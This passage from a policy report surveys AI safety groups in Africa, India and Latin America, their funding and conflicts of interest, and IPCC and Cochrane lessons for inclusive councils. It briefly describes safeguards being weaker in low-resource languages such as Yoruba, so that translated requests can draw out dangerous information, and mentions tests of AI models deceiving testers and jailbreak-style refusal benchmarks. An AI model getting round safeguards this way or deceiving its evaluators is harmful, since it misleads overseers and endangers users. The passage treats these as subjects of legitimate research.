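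AI Safety South Africa, which Leo Hyams founded in Cape Town, works more closely with northern institutions. Hyams led a team that completed four tasks for a bounty programme at Britain's AI Security Institute. From January to April 2026 the group ran a research fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, more than 1,000 people applied and each place cost about $20,500. Stipends took 46% of that (about $9,400) and computing took 2% (about $410).

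The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that two fellows presented a tool for exploring whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. Another fellow built a framework for testing whether an agent can identify when it is appropriate to share private information.

The ten fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African, so at least six fellows came from outside Africa. None of the eight mentors named in the announcement works at an African institution. The programme brought research to Africa but did much less to involve African researchers. This was partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted to offer a cheaper base than Britain or the United States and to help researchers who have trouble getting visas there. South African fellows may also gain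 more from an international group than from a local one. A donor who wants more African researchers in the field would still need to know how many of the fellows were African.

AI Safety South Africa appears to have changed its name to Cape Institute for Safe AI. A donation page under the new name now has the same description as the group's older page.

### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

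The University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The hub belongs to a network of twelve AI laboratories at African public universities. Britain's foreign ministry and the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body, fund the network. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the hub as the first of the twelve to specialise in policy and governance.

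The hub studies harms that are already happening. UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists research on gender-based violence involving AI, tools that detect disinformation in African languages, and red-teaming methods for African-trained AI systems. The hub also plans university courses, quarterly hackathons and a diplomacy curriculum for African policymakers. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* advertises research opportunities for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

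These numbers are small for a body with "African" in its name, but training 20 students could make a difference to such a small field. The field's projects also share leaders. Jonathan Shock directs the university's AI initiative, helps to lead the hub, and was one of the Cape Town fellowship's university partners. A disagreement between a few people, or one resignation, could affect several projects at once.

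### The proposal for an African AI safety institute

In August 2025, a month before the hub opened, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, called for an African AI safety institute. Their plan had four other parts:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages
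- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

They supported the plan with a survey of 41 African countries. Only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, by the government or anyone else. No country had a dedicated institute, including Kenya, which has a seat in the government network and sent its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, to the network's launch.

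A government could pass the survey with a policy document that it never puts into practice. The survey also covers accuracy and reliability in general, so it is weak evidence of preparation for the most advanced models. The 26.8% figure probably understates the gap in frontier testing.

A shortage of computing power is a serious obstacle to closing that gap. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and warn that African groups would struggle to run the large automated tests that many institutes perform. A continental institute could pool money for these tests and bargain collectively for access to models.

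The 25 authors include Shock, Abungu and an employee of IDRC, which later funded the hub. Several lead or fund organisations that a new African programme might pay, so they have an interest in the proposal. Their interest does not weaken the evidence about computing power, but a government considering the plan would want advice from someone who could not benefit from it.

Sixteen months later, no continental institute appears to exist. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) noted in September that several calls for one had produced nothing, and the hub that opened that month is a university project with no official status across the continent. Some governments have acted alone. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026), but its remit is AI in general, not safety specifically.

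Eswatini, a country of just over a million people, has launched a centre for AI safety standards. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the centre should help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and rely less on outside assessments. Standards for businesses could be useful, but they would not give Africa a laboratory that can test frontier models.

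### The Global South network launched in New Delhi

At India's AI summit on 20 February 2026, five organisations launched a network of research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The summit programme listed it as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but its founders called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders were Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, the International Innovation Corps and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

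Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, said many Global South countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent groups close to real users could find risks that laboratories miss. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records her plans for five projects:

- tests of how AI models perform in many languages
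- a classification of AI harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools for health information help doctors

Thigo, the Kenyan envoy, called the network "timely but also late", because the Global South had been shut out of earlier talks on safety. He also said the "global north" of AI consisted of two countries and a few companies. This is an exaggeration, but it helps explain why the network might find allies in Europe.

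Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what the network could find. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken would use a phrase that translates word for word as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that took the phrase literally might tell her to drink more when she needs a midwife. A test written in English would miss this mistake, and so would one translated from English, because the translator would start from the wrong phrase. The tester needs to know what a pregnant woman would say in her own language.

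The number of languages also makes the work expensive. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50 of them. If one careful medical test cost $20,000 per language, covering those 50 would cost $1 million and covering 2,000 would cost $40 million, not counting repeat tests on new models. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised the same difficulty and asked for continuous evaluation instead of a single round.

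The network's finances are unclear. Digital Watch mentions no budget in its summary of the launch, but says Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure and share data. Abhishek Singh of India's government AI programme said the idea took shape in talks between his team and Aneja. Both relationships could be useful, but they create conflicts of interest. Microsoft sells AI to governments and would benefit from lenient buying guidelines. The Indian government promotes AI and might prefer that the network not examine the government's welfare systems.

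Aneja said the network would launch all five projects within a year, by February 2027. None appears to have produced published results by early December 2026. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate. Because so many new bodies are competing for the same few experts, the network will need results soon to keep their attention.

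### Joining, building or remaking in Latin America

A Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin American work on catastrophic AI risk in 2026 described three ways to take part. The first is to join northern institutions, for example by working at a British research centre. The second is to build parallel institutions at home, with local models and computing power. The third is to take northern methods and remake them for local needs. The researcher calls this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term from the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s, who wanted to absorb foreign art without copying or rejecting it.

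Joining an institute in the north is the quickest route for an individual, and several Brazilian, Argentine and Peruvian researchers already work at one, but this builds little in Latin America itself. Two of the region's best-known training programmes, Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members, is now probably the largest group. It runs courses and a six-month scholarship, and its members have published papers on monitoring AI models' written reasoning. They did much of this work at short hackathons because no university in the region has a laboratory devoted to technical AI safety. A student who does well at the hub will probably have to emigrate to find a permanent job in the field.

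The best-known attempt to build AI locally is LatamGPT, an open model trained on regional texts in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. Chile's national AI centre coordinates the group that made it. Owning the model gives Latin America more control over it but does not make it safe, and the group does not seem to have published systematic safety tests. Governments have also been slow to set up AI safety institutes. Some lists credit Brazil with one, but the institute it announced in 2025 does not appear to be operating yet.

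MiJaBench, a test that researchers at Brazil's Federal University of Goiás helped create, illustrates the third approach. It uses a standard northern method, trying to trick a model into producing harmful text, but does so in both English and Portuguese and varies the minority group that the text attacks. The test showed that how likely a model is to refuse can depend heavily on the group.

If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests to insult one group and 60 of 100 to insult another, its average refusal rate of 75% hides the fact that it insults the second group four times as often. The model's developer could use this result to improve the model everywhere, not just in Brazil.

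The third approach is the most promising for a region with little money, because it lets researchers offer something that northern laboratories find hard to produce themselves. It still depends partly on the second approach, because without permanent jobs and computing power at home, the people who wrote the Portuguese test may not be there to update it for next year's models.

### How much "safety" should cover

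Segun and colleagues want AI safety to include social, economic and environmental harm as well as technical failures and threats to human existence. They discuss police use of facial recognition in Uganda, where activists fear the government will use it against its opponents. They also worry about discarded computer hardware and about call centres and other outsourced services, in which Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association.

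Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist, said at the hub's launch that Western approaches had dominated AI safety and often left out "the lived realities of the Global South". She called for tests in many languages, investment in regional infrastructure and public participation in decisions about AI (UCT News, *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates*, 2025). Thigo wanted safety to cover bias, misinformation and environmental damage throughout an AI system's life.

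Segun and colleagues take their three main categories (malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole) from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in the field, therefore shares the African researchers' view that job losses belong in a discussion of AI safety.

The main argument for defining AI safety more narrowly is that labour ministries, unions and environmental groups already work on jobs and waste, whereas very few people study how humans could lose control of advanced AI. If a ten-person institute split its staff evenly across five subjects, the two studying loss of control could easily be the only people in the country doing so. They would also need different skills from their colleagues, since someone who can measure pollution at a dump in Accra cannot necessarily tell whether an AI model is deceiving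 its testers.

The dispute over AI safety's focus on catastrophic risks does not split along north-south lines. In 2025 the ILINA Program, an African group, described the mission of AI safety as preventing "catastrophic or existential risks". Some of the best-known critics of that focus, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, work in the United States. They argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI systems already harm.

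ILINA has since suggested a useful test for its 2026 research on threats to the Global South. The work should concentrate on harms "that would not occur without frontier AI systems". This would probably include a gang using AI agents to defraud pensioners through thousands of conversations in Kiswahili, but probably not police cameras in Kampala, however much damage they did, because facial recognition existed long before frontier models.

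The test suits a fellowship that can support only a few researchers. A public institute in a country where nobody else inspects AI needs a wider remit, but it should say how much of its budget goes to each type of harm, so that loss of control isn't overlooked in favour of more familiar problems.

Some research serves both sides. Safeguards tend to work less well in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. This puts Yoruba speakers at risk, and anyone who can translate a request into Yoruba can use the gap to get dangerous information. The Cape Town fellowship also covered "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could gradually lose control of the economy and the state as AI takes over their roles. Latin Americans who have long worried about dependence on foreign technology would recognise much of that argument.

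### Who pays, and what donors can influence

The table shows the published grants and pledges to these groups. None of the donors is based in Africa, India or Latin America.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $369,000 recommended in 2025 |
| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $117,000 |
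| AI Safety South Africa | Britain's AI Security Institute | $134,000 |
| AI Safety South Africa's fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 pledged |
| AI Safety South Africa's fellowship | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 |
| African Hub | IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry | Not stated in IDRC's announcement |
| Carreras con Impacto (mentoring and courses in Spanish) | Open Philanthropy | $189,000 |

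The figures for South Africa are from Manifund, and Open Philanthropy lists its grant to Carreras con Impacto among its awards. The sums are tiny by the field's standards. ILINA's share was about 1% of the $34.3 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2025 round. The Brazilian researcher estimates that Open Philanthropy has given roughly $800,000, in a handful of grants, to build up the field in Latin America. Coefficient gave about 500 times as much to AI safety worldwide in 2025 alone.

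A group can depend heavily on even a small grant. ILINA's grant would pay for about 30 stipends at $12,000 each, so if Tallinn lost interest, the fellows for a year or more might lose their places. Some of these groups also rely on American charities, known as fiscal sponsors, to hold their money. ILINA receives its grant through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the South African group uses a similar organisation called Ashgro. Fiscal sponsors make it easier for small foreign groups to accept American donations, but a sponsor could also refuse a payment or close.

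Donors have the most visible influence over the Cape Town fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped to pay for it, set its research direction, and supplied two of the four members of its advisory committee. Fellows could work on other subjects, such as how AI affects Cape Town's call centres, only if another funder agreed to support them. The foundation therefore largely chose the research questions, though there is no evidence that it interfered with anyone's findings.

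ILINA's experience suggests that funding from the global North does not necessarily determine a group's agenda. ILINA has added more African subjects since its early years, even though Tallinn is best known for worrying about human extinction. The fund's advisers may have helped, since about a fifth of ILINA's recommended grant came from the fund's Fairness Track, with most of the rest from the Main Track. But these donors still value the subjects ILINA studies, and a group that rejected the idea of catastrophic AI risk altogether might have found it harder to raise money from them.

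The African Hub has a more awkward conflict of interest. It plans to teach diplomacy to African policymakers, who may later negotiate with Britain and Canada, which fund the hub. For example, African governments might want the right to inspect foreign AI models before companies sell them in Africa, and Britain might oppose this to protect its own firms. A lecturer whose salary came from the British foreign ministry might then hesitate to teach students how to defeat the British position. The hub could reduce the problem by funding that course from another source.

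None of these groups represents a region just because its staff come from there. ILINA selects its fellows, the university appoints the hub's leaders, and the New Delhi network consists of organisations that chose to join. These groups can bring knowledge that northern institutes lack, but ordinary people in their regions have no more say in their decisions than in METR's.

Replacing northern grants with money from local governments would not necessarily make the groups more independent. Segun and colleagues point out that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. A researcher investigating police cameras in Kampala would probably be safer with a Canadian grant than with one from the Ugandan government, although the Canadian funder could decline to renew it.

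## What inclusion would require of a research or advocacy body

A safety group can appoint people from many countries fairly easily, but those people will achieve little if they cannot spare the time, get a visa or follow the discussion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for 195 member governments, has worked on these problems since its early years. Cochrane, the medical research network, has dealt with the related problem of limiting ties to companies without losing too many experts.

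### The case for inclusion and the objections

Supporters of inclusion usually argue that it makes a body's conclusions more legitimate, adds local knowledge, and leads to rules that more states will obey.

Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, illustrates the importance of legitimacy with the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. A few large economies led both, and both seem to have faltered because the countries left out distrusted them. One objection to inclusion is that larger groups take longer to agree. For example, by October 2026 the IPCC's members had failed at six meetings in a row to decide when to publish their next reports (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026)). In December they agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision again, until March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget,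 but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).

The IPCC's consensus rule also contributed to the deadlock. At a meeting in Lima in 2025, most countries wanted to finish the reports in 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action, but a minority was able to block the decision. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reports that both sides appealed to inclusion. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser", while Vanuatu said that delay would deprive countries of science they needed for negotiations. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the faster timetable would give authors less than three years. A research body could settle such a dispute by majority vote and publish the minority's objections, which could allow a large body to decide faster than a small one that needs everyone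 to agree.

Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought the blocking governments had genuine concerns but suspected that they also used complaints about capacity to hide other reasons for wanting delay. Small island states with even fewer officials had not made the same complaints. This kind of state interference is less of a danger where members serve as individuals, as on the UN's AI panel.

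The argument from local knowledge is stronger. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues) gives the example of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service that lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty but also exposed its users to new kinds of fraud. A regulator who has dealt with that fraud may foresee AI scams that a laboratory in California would miss.

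Sceptics reply that few people understand frontier models and most of them work in a handful of countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. This is a real constraint on technical work, but a body that studies AI fraud does not need every member to know how to train a model. It can list the skills it needs and choose members to cover them.

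The claim that countries obey rules because they helped to write them is the weakest of the three. Podar and colleagues cite the contaminated Chinese infant formula of 2008, which affected more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. The scandal shows that one country's weak rules can harm others, but it does not show that this claim is true. As Adan acknowledges, rules can spread from a small group. A minimum tax on companies began in talks among the OECD and G20 countries and later drew in more than 130. Research and advocacy bodies do not make rules, so their best reasons for including more people are to notice more risks and earn more trust.

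### What the IPCC's efforts changed

Each of the IPCC's three working groups has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs sit on the bureau that selects the authors. A trust fund pays for people from developing countries and "economies in transition", such as those of eastern Europe, to attend meetings. The table combines figures from Tandon (2023), *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*; Tandon (2025), *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*; and IPCC (2025).

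| Assessment | Authors at Global South institutions | Authors from developing or transition countries, by the IPCC's count |
|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 11% | Not given |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 38% | 44% |
| Seventh (in preparation) | 42% | 51% |

The IPCC's figures are higher, probably because they are based on citizenship, while Tandon's are based on where authors work. Tandon also finds that half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of Global South countries.

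The IPCC's rules do not fully explain this increase, because universities in China, India and Brazil also grew greatly over the same period. The gains are also uneven. About 70 of the seventh assessment's 664 authors work in Africa, only slightly more than the 59 who work in Britain.

The influence of IPCC participants from developing countries has changed less than their numbers. In an IPCC survey that drew 533 replies, only 65% agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully. Debra Roberts, the first woman from Africa to co-chair a working group, told Tandon that there is "a big difference between achieving better numbers and actually having agency". *Adverse Climate* reports participants' accounts of colleagues marginalising contributions from the Global South, and warns that well-meant reforms could become tokenistic.

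Yamina Saheb, an author of the sixth assessment, complained to The Intercept (2022) that the economic models behind the reports assume the south will stay poor and the north rich. If she is right, three decades of wider recruitment did not remove an assumption that matters greatly to the countries the new authors came from.

### From an open call to a share of the agenda

A body that wants a wider membership should start with nominations. Most IPCC candidates must apply through an office of their own government, and Adam Standring, who studies the IPCC, told Tandon that some countries favour people who are "friendly" to the government. One African author never heard back from their government's office and applied through an international organisation instead. An AI safety group can let people nominate themselves, as the UN did for its AI panel. It should also explain how it will choose among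 them, since Saheb thought the people who selected IPCC authors tended to pick those they already knew.

Successful candidates then need time. IPCC authors work without pay, and according to a letter from the IPCC to governments, a lead author's work takes several months, in addition to meetings. Lack of time was the most common barrier in the survey, at 55%. A professor in Oxford may count this work as part of her job, while a consultant in Accra loses income every day he spends on it. A daily fee would help the consultant most. Roberts noticed that the authors with the fewest resources were the ones who dropped out as the sixth assessment dragged on.

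Travel support has to allow for visas as well as fares. If a group announces a meeting in San Francisco three weeks ahead, a researcher in Lagos will probably miss it even with a free ticket. Setting dates a year ahead and varying the location would both help. The six IPCC sessions that failed to settle the timetable took place in Türkiye, Bulgaria, China, Peru, Thailand and Ethiopia, so no single country's visa rules could keep the same people out every time.

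Members also need to be able to follow the discussion. IPCC authors work in English, and only 76% of those who answered the survey agreed that colleagues with poor English were treated with respect. The IPCC plans to translate its next reports into five languages if it can afford to, but this helps readers rather than authors. Interpreters would make meetings easier. Between meetings, a group could accept written comments in any language and translate them, which costs much less than interpreting.

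Online meetings save on travel but can exclude people in other ways. Julia Steinberger, an IPCC author, told The Intercept that when work moved online during the pandemic, many researchers "simply were cut off from the process altogether". Valérie Masson-Delmotte, then a co-chair, saw that online meetings also made it easier for some people who were pregnant or caring for relatives to take part. A group could offer both online and in-person meetings and keep each vote open for two days, so that a member whose connection fails, or who is asleep when the meeting starts, can still vote.

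Checking the evidence costs money too. Saheb thought paywalled journals were the biggest obstacle for IPCC authors in poorer countries, but in AI safety, computing power and access to models are likely to matter more. Suppose a council receives a report that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in Kiswahili. A member at a rich laboratory can repeat the test that afternoon, while a member in Kampala may have to take the figure on trust. The council could give every member the same testing budget and an engineer's help. It should buy the computing power itself rather than accept free credits from an AI company. Developers would still decide who could test their unreleased models.

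Staff often write the first drafts, so it matters where a group hires. The IPCC's working group on cutting emissions has a support unit in Malaysia. The IPCC allotted the unit an extra 904,508 Swiss francs from money that Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States had earmarked for it (IPCC, 2025). An AI safety group in London could similarly create permanent posts in Nairobi or Buenos Aires, where most of the field's openings are short fellowships. Junior posts alone would not be enough. InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Climate Excellence* reports that 57 early-career scientists from developing and transition countries are joining the IPCC's seventh assessment, mainly to give technical and coordination support to the authors.

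Finally, new members need to help choose the questions. Paired co-chairs are a good model because they give developing countries a say from the start, but the agenda also needs protection from late changes. Many poorer countries skipped the IPCC's session in March 2026 because the disputed timetable was not on the provisional agenda. Countries including India and Saudi Arabia then had it added at the last minute, Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief. A council could close its agenda six weeks before each meeting and hold later items for the next one. An advocacy group could go further by letting members in each region choose one campaign a year, funded by a fixed share of the budget.

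### Cochrane's limits on authors with company ties

Many of the doctors who know most about a drug have taken money from its maker, so Cochrane limits such ties without banning all of them. Its rules once required more than half of a review's authors to be free of relevant financial conflicts, and Cochrane proposed raising this to two-thirds. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules that took effect in October 2020. The first and last authors, who usually have the most responsibility, must also have no such conflicts.

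Cochrane's rules cover the previous three years. Anyone who has worked in that time for a company with a financial interest in the topic cannot be an author. A doctor who has only taken speaking fees or owned shares may join, but counts towards the one-third of authors allowed to have conflicts. Money from the maker of a competing treatment also counts as a conflict, which makes Cochrane stricter than AEF-1.

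Cochrane also uses a form of partial recusal. A researcher who helped run a trial can help write a review that covers it, but cannot set the review's criteria for including studies. Other authors must decide whether that trial qualifies, extract its data and judge its quality. This lets the review draw on the researcher's knowledge without having them assess their own trial.

It is hard to say how much Cochrane's tighter 2020 rules on who could write a review have achieved. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews* looked at reviews of treatments for six common conditions. In 2019, before the change, at least one author declared a personal financial conflict in 50% of the Cochrane reviews and 16% of those in other journals, though Cochrane's authors may simply have disclosed more of their conflicts. None of the reviews from China declared any such conflict,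 which suggests that disclosure habits vary a good deal. These figures cannot show whether Cochrane's reviews became less biased after the rules changed.

The rules have two gaps that would matter if an AI safety body copied them. Company money given to an author's university does not count as a conflict if the author cannot access or control it, even if the author's department depends on it. Authors must declare strong opinions, but these never disqualify anyone, so a well-known campaigner for a halt to AI development could lead a review of how dangerous AI is.

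### What a 20-seat council would cost

Suppose an AI safety body creates a council of 20 people from around the world, which meets twice a year for three days. The IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025) gives a standard cost of CHF 4,000 per journey. The IPCC's 2025 budget document adds 17% of travel costs for contingencies and allows CHF 30,000 a day for meetings of its bureau. The table's figures for fees and interpretation are invented.

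| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 20 members × 2 journeys × 4,000 | 160,000 |
| Contingency | 17% of travel | 27,200 |
| Running the meetings | 6 days × 30,000 | 180,000 |
| Members' fees (invented price) | 20 members × 20 days × 500 | 200,000 |
| Interpretation (invented price) | 4 interpreters × 6 days × 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Total | | 591,200 |

The total is probably a little high, because some members would live near the meeting and the IPCC's daily rate may already include some interpretation. It is about 1% of the $71 million that METR raised in six months, but considerably more than the ILINA Program's recommended grant for 2025. A large evaluator could easily afford such a council, while a small African group would need a partner or a smaller council.

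Holding one of the two meetings online would save CHF 93,600 in travel and contingency, plus some of the cost of running the meeting. Dropping the fees would save more than twice as much, but the council would lose members whose employers do not give them paid time for the work.

### How a ban on company ties shrinks the pool

Finding the right 20 people may be harder than paying them. In an invented example, 200 qualified people apply. Forty have worked for a frontier AI company in the past three years, 60 have a lesser tie such as shares or a consulting fee, and 100 have no tie. Only 30 of the 200 know in detail how companies train their models. Of these specialists, 15 are recent employees, ten have lesser ties and five have none. This pattern is plausible because people mostly learn such details at the companies.

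| Rule | Candidates left | Specialists left |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on ties | 200 | 30 |
| No ties in the past three years | 100 | 5 |
| No recent employees, and lesser ties in at most a third of seats | 160 | 15 |
| Any tie allowed, with part-recusal | 200 | 30 |

The full ban halves the pool but removes five-sixths of the specialists. If the council needed four specialists, it would have to accept almost any who were willing. The Cochrane-style rule in the third row leaves a reasonable number to choose from. On a 20-seat council, at most six members could have lesser ties, and the council could require its chair to have none.

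Part-recusal lets people with company ties serve on the council but limits what they may decide. Suppose six of the council's 20 members have ties, two each to companies A, B and C. When the council votes on a report about company A, the two members tied to A step aside and 18 vote. If the council also counts ties to rivals, which could gain from a harsh report, all six step aside and 14 vote. The six could still answer technical questions before leaving the room.

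This council would probably do best to combine the Cochrane-style limit with recusal from votes on any frontier AI company. The council would lose the 15 specialists who had recently worked for a company, but outsiders would have little reason to distrust a decision made by the other 14 members.

The council should also set a minimum value for the financial ties it counts. A researcher at a poorly funded university may depend on an AI company for $500 of free computing credits that a richer university would buy. If the council treated those credits like a $500,000 shareholding, it could exclude the people it was trying to attract.

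### Paying without giving donors control

Donors could pay into a common fund that supports the council, so that no member owes a seat to a particular donor. The IPCC's trust fund works roughly like this, but it still lost its largest contributor, the United States, which had provided 30% of direct contributions over the IPCC's history and gave nothing in the first half of 2025. In 2025 as a whole, the fund received CHF 3.8 million and spent CHF 6.9 million (IPCC, 2026).

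In spring 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News (*Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*) that he had no "existential angst" about money. By June the IPCC had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to the Pacific news service PINA. The December agreement lets work continue, but Robert Vautard, an IPCC co-chair, described the conditions as very difficult.

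Participants from poorer countries would lose the most from cuts, because most of the trust fund's money supports their attendance. The IPCC has already warned governments that it cannot guarantee authors' travel support, and under its plan for severe cuts it would move all meetings online. A second delegate from each developing or transition country at every session would cost an extra CHF 4.3 million over 2026 to 2029, and that funding looks unlikely. A pooled fund therefore needs reserves or multi-year pledges.

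A levy on AI companies could raise far more. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common assessment fund to which each of the largest companies would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would cover the imaginary council for more than ten years. An independent nonprofit would manage the money, and assessors would rotate so that none worked with one company for too long. The proposed fund is for testing models, but a similar one could pay for participation.

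The companies' own industry body would start the fund, however, and contributions would be voluntary, so a company could stop paying after a harsh report. If the law required the payments, no company could withdraw, but the government would gain influence over who received the money. An independent board could reduce this influence if ministers did not appoint it.

An endowment, once raised, gives a group the most freedom. If the council spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need about CHF 14.8 million to cover its costs indefinitely. A donor could instead pay about CHF 3 million in advance to cover five years. Either way, the donor could not punish a finding by cancelling the next year's grant. The council should not invest the money in shares of AI companies. Because a permanent endowment would also protect a council that did poor work, a long grant with a public review near the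 end may be better.

Capping each donor's share of income limits the damage if one withdraws, but it can also leave a group short of money. Suppose one donor offers the council CHF 391,200 a year and four others offer CHF 50,000 each, which together would exactly cover its costs. With a cap of 20%, the council could accept only CHF 50,000 from the large donor, giving it a total of CHF 250,000, or 42% of what it needs. A new group could avoid this by introducing the cap gradually over its first few years.

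A cap should also treat donors as one if their wealth comes from the same company. Otherwise five Anthropic employees could each give 20% and supply the council's whole income.
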